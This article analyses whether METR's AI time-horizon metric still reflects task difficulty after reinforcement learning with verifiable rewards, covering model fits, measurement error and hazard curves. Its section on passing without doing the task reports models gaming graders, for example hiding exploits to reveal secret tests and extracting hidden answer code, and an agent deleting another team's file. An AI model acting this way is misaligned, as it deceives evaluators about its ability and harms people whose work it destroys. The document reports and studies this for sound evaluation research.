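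They compared the fits by cross-validation, dividing the 79 task families into five groups, fitting each model to four groups and predicting the results in the fifth, and repeating this so that each group was predicted once. Splitting a family between groups could put near-copies of a task in both the fitting and test data, which would make prediction too easy. They scored the predictions in 12 ways, combining four scoring rules with three ways of weighting the tasks. Both new models scored better than the shared-slope line on all 12. Much of the gain came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest AIs, the three fits are nearly the same.

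The fitted f is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. An AI therefore needs much less improvement to extend its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading AIs crossed most of the flat stretch between GPT-4 (a horizon of about 4 minutes) and o1 (about 39 minutes), so some of the growth in horizons over that period reflects METR's tasks more than improvement in the AIs.

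RLVR probably didn't cause the flat stretch, because the straight line's poor fit is clearest for AIs of the GPT-4 era, most of which came before RLVR. The flat stretch may instead arise because human time on short tasks includes a lot of overhead. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes and found that reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer often took between a quarter and three quarters of the time.

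Nguyen and Fithian propose two plots for checking whether horizons are meaningful. The first shows each task's estimated difficulty against its human time, with f drawn through the points. A reference line shows the slope f would have if human time explained half of the variation in difficulty. By this standard, human time predicts difficulty well over the whole range, but f is much shallower than the line between 2 and 30 minutes.

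The second plot shows predicted success against AIs' release dates, with one curve for each of seven task lengths from 15 seconds to 16 hours. The curves are far apart where human time affects predicted success, and those for 4 and 15 minutes are close together. If RLVR flattened the curve of success against task length, the seven plotted curves would move closer together from late 2024. But Nguyen and Fithian's fits could hardly show that, because they use the same b and f for every AI, which keeps the spacing almost constant.

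Both of their models also force success rates to fall or stay level as tasks get longer, so they can show flattening but not a reversal. Where success rates rise over some range of task lengths, such a fit tends to produce a level stretch, so the flat part could hide a small reversal. METR's locally fitted line, which was free to rise, provides a partial check. It predicted results on held-out task families about as well as the usual logistic curve did. A large reversal common to many AIs should have made this line predict better than the logistic curve.

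### Tasks of equal length

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 reanalysis by Jonas Moss, measured how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. Moss used a two-parameter model in which a task's difficulty depends on the logarithm of human time plus a random amount. One standard deviation of that random amount has the same effect as multiplying human time by 4.7, so a one-hour task that is one standard deviation harder than is typical for its length is about as hard for AI as a typical 4.7-hour task.

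This variation is large compared with the differences between tasks of similar length. If the random amounts follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen two-hour task is harder for AI than a randomly chosen one-hour task only 62% of the time. The figure rises to 74% for a four-hour task and 85% for a ten-hour task. Human time is still a strong predictor over METR's full range, from one second to 30 hours, because that range covers about 17 doublings and the standard deviation is only a little over two doublings.

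Some of this apparent variation is error in the human times. In a reply to Moss, Barry pointed out that the analysis treats researchers' rough estimates of task length as measured times. Moss also saw little curvature in the relation between human time and difficulty, whereas Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian's result is the stronger evidence because they tested their spline on held-out tasks, while Moss judged the curvature from a plot of the residuals.

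Variation among tasks of equal length flattens the overall success curve, even if each doubling of length makes a typical task much harder. Suppose the log-odds of success on a typical task fall by 1 with each doubling. With Moss's spread, success averaged over all tasks would fall by only about 0.6 in log-odds per doubling, close to what METR observed in 2025. So RLVR could flatten the curve without changing how difficulty rises on average, just by making some long tasks easy while leaving others as hard as before. A model that gives each task one difficulty for all AIs could not represent this change.

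### Predicting human time from AI results

If difficulty for AI tracks human time closely enough, it should be possible to work backwards and predict how long a task takes people from how AIs do on it. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tried this. They fitted a two-parameter model to AI results on METR's 170 original tasks and four other benchmarks, counting an AI as successful at a METR task if it passed at least half of its attempts. They then used METR's tasks to convert difficulty into human time:

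log(human time) = slope × difficulty + intercept

This line explains 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponds to 2.26 times as much human time. The difficulty estimates were stable. When Liu and colleagues deleted 70% of the results at random and refitted the model, the new estimates had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the originals.

The researchers compared the predictions with human times on two benchmarks outside METR's suite. For Cybench, a set of cybersecurity competition problems, they used the time that the first human solver took. Among problems that at least one AI solved, the predictions were between half and twice the actual time for 92.3%, but they explained only 45% of the variation in human times. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, the human times were rough categories, such as "15 minutes to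 1 hour". Predicted times rose from each category to the next and matched the categories better than estimates that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 made from the task descriptions.

The drop from 81% to 45% suggests that much of the strength of the relation on METR's tasks comes from their very wide range of lengths. The 45% is still encouraging for human time, since Liu and colleagues fitted the conversion on one set of tasks and tested it on another. The other two benchmarks can't test the conversion, because their human times come from it.

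The method is also badly suited to detecting a change caused by RLVR. If training made a certain kind of eight-hour task easy for AI, the fit would give those tasks a low difficulty and convert it into a short human time. The error would show only if someone had timed people on those tasks. Liu and colleagues' finding that horizons double about every six months is also only partly independent of METR's, because it assumes that the conversion fitted on METR's tasks holds elsewhere.

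### One slope for all AIs

The most relevant published evidence on whether slopes have changed is that a shared slope predicts results on held-out tasks better than separate slopes for each AI. Barry left out one task family at a time, fitted each AI's curve to the rest, and predicted the AI's results on the missing family. He first pulled every AI's slope part of the way towards the average, and the predictions improved the further he pulled. Giving all AIs the same slope, which is the limit of this process, produced the lowest prediction error of all the curves he tried, on both of his measures. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with their own cross-validation, and the shared slope did better on 11 of their 12 scores.

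This is evidence against a large effect of RLVR. If RLVR had reduced the slope from 0.6 to 0.1 in half of the AIs, any single slope would have fit most of them badly, and separate slopes would have predicted much better.

But the result doesn't rule out a modest effect. Each AI's own slope is estimated from a limited number of tasks, so it has a sizable error, and sharing a slope reduces that error. Suppose the true slopes differ between AIs with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the typical error in estimating one is 0.1. Using the average slope for every AI would then be more accurate than using the separate estimates, even though the AIs differ. The shared slope's success therefore shows only that real differences between AIs are small compared with the errors in measuring them.

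*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a blog post from early 2026, found that the separate slopes had become flatter over time, but the trend was noisy. Even among OpenAI's models alone, release date explained only about 30% of the variation, though the trend was statistically significant (p ≈ 0.04).

A commenter disputed the trend and listed the ratio of the 50% to the 80% horizon for a series of OpenAI models. The slope equals 1.39 divided by the base-2 logarithm of this ratio, so the list allows a rough comparison of slopes between models from before and after RLVR.

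| OpenAI model | 50% horizon divided by 80% horizon | Implied slope |
|---|---|---|
| **Before RLVR became widespread** | | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 3.49 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4 | 5.54 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 5.87 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4 (January 2024 version) | 4.47 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 4.30 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 5.48 | 0.56 |
| **Trained with RLVR** | | |
| o1-preview | 4.76 | 0.62 |
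| o1 | 6.76 | 0.50 |
| o3 | 4.39 | 0.65 |
| o4-mini | 4.93 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 5.18 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 5.36 | 0.57 |

The five GPT-4 models have an average slope of 0.59, and so do the six models trained with RLVR. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.03, based on the scatter within each group. The trend towards flatter slopes in these figures depends heavily on GPT-3.5, a much weaker model. RLVR clearly has not removed the slope from OpenAI's models, though a reduction of about a tenth would be hard to detect with so few models.

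Slopes look somewhat different for other developers' models. The three largest ratios in the discussion belong to Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek's R1-0528 and xAI's Grok 4, and they imply slopes of about 0.41, 0.45 and 0.49. All three models came out after RLVR had become widespread. But picking the three most extreme cases exaggerates any difference, and the ratios come from fits METR made before correcting an error that made all its curves slightly too shallow.

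The comparison is also biased, so equal slopes could hide some real flattening. The GPT-4 models have horizons within the flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes, so a straight-line fit is shallower for them than it would be elsewhere. Most of the later models have horizons beyond that stretch, so their slopes should have been steeper if nothing else had changed.

### A direct test

A better analysis would use Nguyen and Fithian's spline to account for the flat stretch, and would estimate a single effect of RLVR instead of 26 separate slopes. The model would be

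logit p = aⱼ − (b + g·Rⱼ)·f(log₂ t)

where Rⱼ is 1 if AI j had RLVR and 0 if it did not. The slope is b for AIs without RLVR and b + g for AIs with it. If g is near zero, RLVR has not changed the slope. If g is near −b, it has flattened the curve completely. A positive g would mean a steeper curve, which is what the training experiments suggest might happen if developers trained mostly on short tasks.

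For example, suppose that f is a straight line, b is 0.6 and g is −0.3. Among AIs that succeed at half of one-hour tasks, those trained without RLVR would succeed at 14% of eight-hour tasks and those trained with it at 29%.

Pooling the AIs makes this test much more sensitive than comparing separate slopes. If each AI's slope had an independent error of 0.1, the difference between two groups of 13 would have an error of about 0.04. The real gain would be smaller because the AIs attempt the same tasks, so the errors in their slopes are partly shared.

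Psychometricians call this kind of problem differential item functioning, which occurs when two groups of test-takers with the same overall ability have different chances of answering a question correctly. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) applied the idea to translated AI benchmarks. The researchers checked whether translation made each question harder or easier than expected, given that some languages are harder for AI overall. To put the languages on the same scale, they used the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages.

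A similar analysis of METR's tasks would estimate how much easier or harder each task is for AIs with RLVR than for equally able AIs without it. Plotting these shifts against human time would show flattening if long tasks had become relatively easier. It could also show a reversal, if the curve weren't forced to fall. It could show a split if checkable tasks had shifted and other tasks of the same length had not, but testing for this would require adding tasks that a program can't grade. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) describe a method that could help. They had a language model rate coding tasks on features such as how easy a solution is to verify, and used the ratings to help predict IRT difficulty.

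Nobody appears to have published either version of the test for RLVR. METR's data are public, so fitting the equation would be fairly easy, but interpreting g would be much harder.

### Why RLVR is hard to isolate

Release date is the most obvious confounder, because nearly all the AIs with RLVR are newer than those without it. Over the same period, developers also changed their training data and built AIs that can handle longer inputs, and g would include the effects of these changes. Adding release date to the equation would not help much, because it is so closely correlated with RLVR. The uncertain human times of the longest tasks would also distort newer AIs' curves the most, since most of those AIs' failures are on these tasks.

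Model size is a confounder because larger AIs may lose less accuracy on long tasks, as the experiments with chained problems suggest. Developers rarely publish the size of their leading models, so analysts cannot easily adjust for it.

The software around the AI, called its scaffold, may matter as well. METR used a different scaffold for o1-preview and o1 than for earlier AIs, because the two models seemed to struggle with using tools. The scaffold therefore changed at the same time as RLVR arrived, which makes their effects hard to separate. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, found a more extreme version of this problem in public results on SWE-bench Verified, where 93 of 111 models appear in only one scaffold. Among the few models and scaffolds that appear in several combinations, the model accounted for 81% of the variation in ability and the scaffold for 14%. Scaffolds are therefore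 probably not the main source of differences between AIs, but g might be small enough for them to matter.

AIs trained with RLVR also tend to write much longer reasoning before they answer, so they use more computing power per attempt. In *KCSAT-ML*, Park, Kim and Kim (2026) tested AIs on 339 mathematics problems from South Korea's university entrance exam and compared the results with students' error rates on each problem. The same model, GPT-5.1, solved 9% of the problems with reasoning turned off and 93% with it set to high. With reasoning on, AIs produced about 100 more tokens for each additional percentage point in the students' error rate. Student error rates explained 27% of the variation in AIs' average accuracy per problem without extended reasoning and 18% with it.

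That looks like flattening, but part of the drop may be because the best AIs got nearly everything right, which leaves little variation to explain. The human measure is also an error rate, not a completion time. Still, GPT-5.1 had the same training in both settings, so extra computing power can change which problems an AI fails without any further RLVR.

Whether to adjust for reasoning length depends on the purpose of the test, since RLVR is a large part of why AIs can use long reasoning productively. A test of whether a time horizon is still meaningful should let each AI reason as it normally would, while a test of whether RLVR itself changes which tasks are hard should give both groups the same token budget.

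Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) tested small AI models on deliberately obscured code. Across tasks, reasoning models' accuracy had a correlation of 0.30 to 0.47 with people's accuracy, while the correlation for ordinary chat and coding models was close to zero. Human difficulty therefore predicted failure better for the reasoning models, which is the opposite of flattening.

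Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, tracked a 1.5-billion-parameter model during RLVR. They used probes, which are simple formulas that predict a quantity from a network's internal activity. As training went on, a probe for how hard people find a problem became more accurate, while a probe for difficulty estimated from AI results became less accurate. However, a model can represent human difficulty internally without failing at the problems people find hard. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that models continue to encode human difficulty even when it no longer predicts their mistakes. Success rates are therefore needed to determine whether the curve has flattened.

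The small number of AIs also limits these analyses. Bulut cites a warning that IRT estimates for individual tasks are poor with about 30 test-takers, and Nguyen and Fithian had 26 AIs. Estimating a single g from so few is realistic, but estimates of separate shifts for 228 tasks would be mostly noise.

Matched pairs of models would avoid most of these problems. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, compared six reasoning models with ordinary models of the same family and size, using Rasch difficulties estimated from 32 models. They studied the models' internal activity, but the same design would suit METR's tasks. However, only one of the six reasoning models was trained with reinforcement learning, while the other five learned to reason by imitating the output of stronger models. Developers could make a cleaner comparison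 by running METR's tasks on copies of one model saved before, during and after RLVR, with the same scaffold and token limits, and estimating the slope at each stage.

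## Measurement errors that can look like a broken measure

Measurement error can make a success curve look flat or uneven even when longer tasks are harder for a model. The distortion is worst for the newest models, which have also had the most RLVR, so it is easy to mistake for an effect of training.

### Dips in Claude's results

The clearest published dip is in the results of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *How to game the METR plot*, a blog post from late 2025, notes that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range where leading models' horizons lay in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours, but never succeeded on any of the six tasks of two to four hours. Because one smooth curve had to fit both results, its fitted 50% horizon was 59 minutes, even though it succeeded more often than not on tasks longer than that.

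The table adds figures for two later Anthropic models. METR published Claude Opus 4.5's scores on the eight-hour RE-Bench problems, and Cotra counted how many of the longest tasks Opus 4.6 could do.

| Model | Human time | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1–2 hours | 8 | about 60% success |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2–4 hours | 6 | 0% success |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 hours (RE-Bench only) | 5 | about 40% success |
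| Claude Opus 4.6 | over 8 hours | 19 | at least one success on 14 tasks, reliable success on 4 |

A fall from 60% to zero is not a reversal, because success is still lower on the longer tasks. A reversal would require the model's success rate to rise again on tasks longer than four hours. Opus 4.5 comes closer to that, since the blog post suggests that its accuracy was still low on tasks of two to four hours, while success on eight-hour tasks helped raise its horizon.

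Six failures in a row could be bad luck. With a horizon of 59 minutes and a slope of 0.6, a model should succeed on about 28% of three-hour tasks. If it always succeeds or always fails at a given task, and the tasks are unrelated, it would fail all six 14% of the time. But those six failures helped lower the estimated horizon to 59 minutes. A curve with the same slope that passes through 60% on tasks of one to two hours predicts 44% success at three hours, which makes the chance of six failures only 3%.

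The subject of the tasks explains the dip better than luck does. Most of the six failed tasks were cybersecurity contests, which involve breaking into a system to find a hidden piece of text. According to the blog post, Anthropic may have been wary of training models on these dangerous skills in early 2025. If so, the six failures share one cause and amount to little more than a single observation. The dip would then be evidence that performance differs by subject, and it would appear at two to four hours only because METR's cybersecurity tasks happen to be that long.

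Conversely, a band with many machine learning and programming tasks will look easy because labs train heavily on those subjects. Opus 4.6's jump on RE-Bench, where the problems all involve optimisation, may be an example. An analyst could separate length from subject by comparing half-hour and three-hour cybersecurity tasks, but METR's suite has too few of each for a firm answer.

One commenter on the blog post looked at METR's histograms for other models and thought their success rates might also collapse beyond two hours. These histograms add less evidence than they seem to, because every model attempted the same tasks. If one range of completion times contains several unusually hard tasks, many models will show the same dip there.

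### How many tasks a reversal needs

If a model's true success rate is 50% in a band of 14 tasks, the standard error of its measured rate is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 14) = 0.13

or about 13 percentage points. The difference between two such bands has a standard error of about 19 points. If success is really 50% in both, the longer band will come out at least 20 points ahead about one time in seven. A 20-point reversal is therefore weak evidence that the curve rises, since a flat curve would often produce one.

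A 20-point reversal, with higher success in the longer band, is somewhat better evidence against an ordinary falling curve. If the slope is 0.6 and the bands are one doubling apart, success might be 57% in the shorter band and 43% in the longer one, and a reversal that large would appear about 3% of the time. However, anyone who looks through 26 models and several pairs of bands has many chances to find one.

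This calculation treats each task as a single pass or failure, although METR runs each model about eight times per task. The extra runs reduce the standard error only a little, because a model often passes a task every time or fails it every time. With results as consistent as GPT-5's near its horizon, the standard error for 14 tasks is still about 11 points. Similar tasks from the same family raise the error again.

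A suite would need roughly 100 tasks in each of the two bands to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 20-point reversal at the usual 5% significance level. METR's suite has 228 tasks in total, ranging from one second to 30 hours, so it could reveal only a very large reversal. None of the published dips is strong evidence of one.

### What happens without the very short tasks

*How to game the METR plot* also argues that the relation between human time and success looks good only because of the items that take people less than a minute. A commenter on the post reran METR's analysis without those items. Human time then explained 51% of the variation in models' average success, down from 83%. But average success still fell by 7.6 percentage points for each doubling of human time, close to the 7.2 points in the full data.

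One of METR's researchers replied that a narrower range of task lengths always lowers the share of variation that human time explains. If every task took people 47 minutes, human time would explain none of the variation, even if it were an excellent guide to difficulty over a wider range. The commenter's result supports this, since the fall in success per doubling of human time hardly changed. The result also shows how much other factors, including errors in the recorded human times, matter on tasks longer than a minute.

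### Guesses in place of measurements

Most tasks in METR's original suite took human contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR therefore released a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. The new suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the 228-task results from this suite.

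Timing people on such tasks is expensive, and often nobody finishes. METR typically had about four human attempts per task, but Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 tasks (about 66) have no valid measured time. For these, METR relies on an expert's estimate or sometimes on how long someone took while testing the task for faults. Estimates are more common among the longest tasks, as Cotra notes, and those tasks largely determine the horizons of the strongest models.

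METR compared the times of people who succeeded at the same task and found that about 80% were within a factor of three of the task's true length. It also checked estimates that researchers had made before anyone completed the task, and 80% of those were within a factor of four. An estimate of eight hours could therefore easily belong to a task that takes two hours or one that takes thirty.

### Attenuation

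Random errors in human time make a success curve look flatter than it is. Suppose that a group of tasks all have a recorded time of eight hours, but some really take three hours and others twenty. The model does well on the first kind and badly on the second, so its average success at "eight hours" is a blend of the two. The same blending happens at every recorded length, which makes success rates at different lengths more alike. Statisticians call this attenuation. Its approximate size is

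observed slope ≈ true slope × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the true logarithm of human time across tasks and E is the variance of the errors. The formula is exact for a straight-line fit with errors that are unrelated to a task's true length, and only a rough guide for a logistic curve.

METR's error has a standard deviation of about 1.1 doublings for one person's time and about 1.5 doublings for an estimate. The table applies the formula to a model with a true slope of 0.6, assuming that true task lengths are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale and that all the human times come from the same kind of source.

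| Source of human times | Standard deviation of error, in doublings | Observed slope, tasks of 2 to 32 hours | Observed slope, tasks of 1 second to 30 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four successful people | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| One successful person | 1.1 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| A researcher's estimate | 1.5 | 0.22 | 0.55 |

Errors in estimated human times hardly affect the slope over METR's full range of task lengths, but over the four doublings from 2 to 32 hours they could cut it by nearly two thirds, even if the model stayed the same. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), a comparison of horizons on different benchmarks, treats a time horizon as meaningless when more than half of the models have slopes below 0.25. A benchmark made only of long tasks with estimated times could fail that test even if human time were a good measure of difficulty.

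For tasks with estimated times, errors as large as METR's would account for nearly half of the variance in difficulty that Moss found among tasks of equal length. For tasks that four people completed, the share would be only about 6%.

### Correcting Opus 4.6's slope

METR tried to estimate what its horizons would be without these errors. It couldn't remove the errors, so it added more noise to the data, making 200 altered copies at each of several noise levels. It then refitted the curves, recorded how the horizons changed as the noise grew, and extended that trend backwards to zero noise.

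For Opus 4.6, this correction cut the 50% horizon by 36%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, and raised the 80% horizon by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes. The slope, which is calculated from the gap between the two horizons, rose from about 0.41 to 0.54.

The corrected slope is about 0.58 after also excluding the publicly available tasks, including the RE-Bench problems on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. That is close to the average of 0.59 for OpenAI's models before and after RLVR became widespread. So errors in human times and a few unusual tasks may account for almost all of the unusual shallowness of Opus 4.6's curve, which was one of the stronger hints of flattening.

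METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain. When it added as much noise as it thought the data already contained, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon rose by anywhere from 0% to 150%, so an analyst can't be confident about subtracting noise.

According to METR, the errors had little effect on the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5. This would be expected if the distortion comes from long tasks with uncertain times. It also means that comparing older and newer models without correcting the errors is biased towards finding flattening.

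The usual logistic curve worsens these errors because it has only two parameters. METR points out that improving on hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon, because the curve can't rise for long tasks without becoming shallower everywhere. Sharing one slope among all models reduces the problem, and with that change the noise correction lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by only 6%.

### Errors that move every task the same way

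Some errors don't flatten the curve. If METR's contractors all took twice as long as typical professionals on every task, every model's horizon would double, but the slopes and the growth rate would stay the same.

ErnestScribbler tested how much the uncertainty in human times affects METR's results. The analysis allowed for the small number of attempts per task, people's failures, and tasks that nobody completed. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Their confidence intervals became 14% wider.

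A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people changed time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For Opus 4.6, an error of that size would put the 12-hour horizon anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. The rate of progress is therefore much more certain than any particular model's horizon.

ErnestScribbler couldn't test for one bias that might change the doubling time. If more skilled people tended to take on the harder tasks, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short. If recorded time rose by a factor of only 1.8 each time a task's true length doubled, success curves would look about 18% steeper than they are, and true horizons would be doubling faster than METR reports.

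METR's timing procedure could have a similar effect. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* objects that people could drop tasks when they weren't making progress, that most attempts effectively ended at eight hours, and that METR averaged only the successful ones. If a task takes most people twelve hours, the recorded times come only from the few who finished within eight. Human times would then be too short mainly for long tasks, which makes curves steeper and could hide some real flattening. Measurement errors therefore don't all bias the answer in the same direction, though random error in the longest tasks is probably the larger problem for recent models.

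A stable doubling time is weak evidence about whether human time still tracks difficulty. *How to game the METR plot* reproduced the steady growth in horizons using only each model's overall accuracy, the spread of task lengths and a fixed slope of 0.7. The calculation doesn't depend on which tasks a model solved, so a model that solved only the long tasks would get the same horizon as one that solved only the short ones, as long as their overall accuracy matched.

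A METR employee replied in the comments that the growth doesn't depend on the logistic curve. It comes from scores rising at a steady rate on tasks whose lengths are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale. The employee added that models do worse on METR's longer tasks, which makes a single number a reasonable summary. That is a separate finding and needs to be checked again for each new generation of models.

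### Passing without doing the task

The success rates can be wrong too. RLVR rewards any attempt the grading program accepts, including one that exploits a fault in the program. If a model learns to exploit such faults in training and does so again in testing, it will pass tasks it can't actually do.

Cheating flattens the curve even if it is equally common at every task length, because a model fails more often on long tasks, so cheating can turn more failures into passes there. The table shows this for a model that, without cheating, would have a 50% horizon of one hour and a slope of 0.6.

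| Undetected cheating | Success on 1-hour tasks | Success on 8-hour tasks | Slope between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 14% | 0.60 |
| Turns 30% of failures into passes at both lengths | 65% | 40% | 0.34 |
| Turns 5% of failures into passes at 1 hour and 30% at 8 hours | 53% | 40% | 0.17 |

In the middle case, the model's 50% horizon would rise from one hour to almost three. If cheating turned more than half of all failures into passes, success would stay above 50% at every task length, and the model would have no 50% horizon.

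METR (2026) ran into this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. It found that the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and scored these attempts.

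Scoring every detected cheating attempt as a failure works well if the model cheats only when it would otherwise have failed, but it understates the ability of a model that also cheats on tasks it could have done honestly. Suppose the model in the table cheats on 5% of one-hour attempts and 30% of eight-hour attempts, whether or not it could have succeeded honestly. If METR catches all of these attempts and scores them as failures, the slope rises from 0.60 to 0.70. Cheating can therefore make the curve look too flat or too steep, depending on how much of it evaluators catch and how they score it.

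Screening is also imperfect. METR notes that the prompts in the scaffold can influence how often a model cheats, so the rate is not a fixed property of the model. Earlier, METR (2025) had people check agents' code by hand for cheating, but reading every attempt becomes slow when the attempts are long.

The same review found that honest passes can also mislead. Code that passed all the human-written tests still needed an estimated 26 minutes of work, on average, before the project could have accepted it. That is about a third of the 1.3 hours the original programmers had taken on average for these jobs. METR calls these estimates very rough.

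Cheating rates differ so much between models that they could distort comparisons between developers. The security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of cheating in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the tracker runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of tests and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

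However, a model's developer doesn't reliably predict its rate. Gray Swan's tracker gives a rate of only 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, another Google model. The tests also cover behavior other than fooling a grader. In one scenario, Faisal writes, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was using. A model's rate in these scenarios may therefore be quite different from its rate on METR's tasks.

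Whether cheating has flattened METR's curves depends on how it varies with task length, which no published figures appear to show. METR could report detected cheating separately for each band of human time. Until it does, a flatter curve for a model that cheats often is weak evidence that long tasks have become easier for it.

### Much longer tasks

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues includes much longer tasks. These make METR's measurements depend even more on estimated times, because few employers would pay several people to spend weeks on the same test problem.

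Including longer tasks can still reduce attenuation, because it widens the range of completion times. If all the times are estimates and the true slope is 0.6, tasks from 2 to 32 hours would give an observed slope of 0.22. Tasks from 2 hours to 512 hours (about three months of full-time work) would give 0.42. This assumes that estimates for the longest tasks are as accurate as METR's earlier ones. They could easily be less accurate, because METR could check its earlier estimates only on tasks that somebody later completed.

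The update includes time-horizon diagnostics, and Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading horizons together with checks like these, especially when a benchmark grows to include longer tasks. On very long tasks, though, a flat stretch in their plot of AI difficulty against human time could mean either that human time no longer predicts AI difficulty or that the estimates are poor.

Fitting one slope to the tasks that people have completed and another to those with estimated times would help to show whether errors in human time or RLVR is flattening the curve. If the errors are responsible, the slope should be steeper on the timed tasks. If RLVR is responsible, newer models should have flatter slopes than older ones even on the timed tasks. The two sets of tasks would need to cover the same range of lengths and similar subjects, so METR would have to time people on at least some of its longest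 tasks.

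## Repeated runs: does length itself cause failure?

Longer tasks could be harder for AI models for two reasons. Length itself might cause failure, because each extra stretch of work adds another chance to fail. Or longer tasks might be more likely to contain something the model can't do, such as a piece of cryptography it doesn't understand. The model would then fail at that part even on its own.

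The two explanations imply different effects of RLVR. If the chance of failure builds up over the length of a task, training that halves the chance of failure per hour of work would double the model's horizon without changing the slope of its success curve. Practice on short tasks would also help with long ones, since long tasks are made up of short stretches. Human time would then be a fairly robust measure of difficulty, at least where tasks that take people longer also take the model more steps.

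If models fail long tasks because they lack certain abilities, human completion time predicts success only because long tasks need those abilities more often. RLVR could teach models the abilities that long checkable tasks need and leave other long tasks as hard as before. That would flatten the curve of success against human time, or split it into separate curves for checkable tasks and other tasks.

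Running a model several times on the same task helps to distinguish bad luck from a missing ability. A model that fails through bad luck should pass on only some runs, while one that lacks a necessary ability should fail every time.

### A constant chance of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest version of the first explanation. An agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human time, so its probability of success is

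p = 2^(−t/h)

where t is the task's human time and h is the agent's half-life, which equals its 50% horizon. An agent with a half-life of two hours succeeds at 71% of one-hour tasks, 25% of four-hour tasks and 6% of eight-hour tasks. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success.

This would explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily do two. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord reasons that a long task contains many subtasks and the agent must complete all of them. A good fit would also suggest that agents rarely recover from their mistakes.

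Because the formula has one adjustable number and METR's logistic curve has two, only the formula requires the 50% horizon to always be 3.1 times the 80% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the two horizons were 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of about four, which Ord considered within the margin of error. But the ratio was between 3.5 and 6.8 for all twelve OpenAI models compared earlier, so real success curves seem consistently shallower than a constant chance of failure would produce.

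Human success rates deviate from the formula even more. In METR's data, about half of human attempts succeeded on 1.5-hour tasks, and more than 20% succeeded on 12-hour tasks. If the chance of failure were constant over time, only 0.4% would succeed at 12 hours. (The paper gives 6.25%, which is the figure for six hours.) People may do better than the formula predicts because they are better at repairing earlier mistakes, though Ord notes that combining results from people of different ability would also slow the decline.

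### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

Statisticians call the risk of failing in the next moment, given survival so far, the hazard. To let the hazard change, they often use the Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter k:

p = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

With k = 1, this is Ord's original formula. The hazard falls as the task goes on if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The table compares the curves for a two-hour horizon, using typical fitted values of k for AI agents and for people.

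| Success curve | 15-minute tasks | 1-hour tasks | 4-hour tasks | 16-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (k = 1) | 92% | 71% | 25% | 0.4% |
| Weibull, typical AI agent (k = 0.6) | 82% | 63% | 35% | 9% |
| Weibull, people (k = 0.37) | 73% | 58% | 41% | 22% |
| Logistic, slope 0.6 | 86% | 65% | 35% | 14% |

Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) dropped the assumption of a constant hazard. A new analysis had fitted Weibull curves to METR's data, and k was significantly below 1 for every model. k had changed little as models improved. Almost all the progress came from a lower hazard throughout the task, as we would expect from better training if the first explanation is right.

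We can't tell from the data which curve is right. The logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, but the Weibull's horizon at 99% reliability is a twentieth of the logistic's. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

### Why mixed tasks look like a falling hazard

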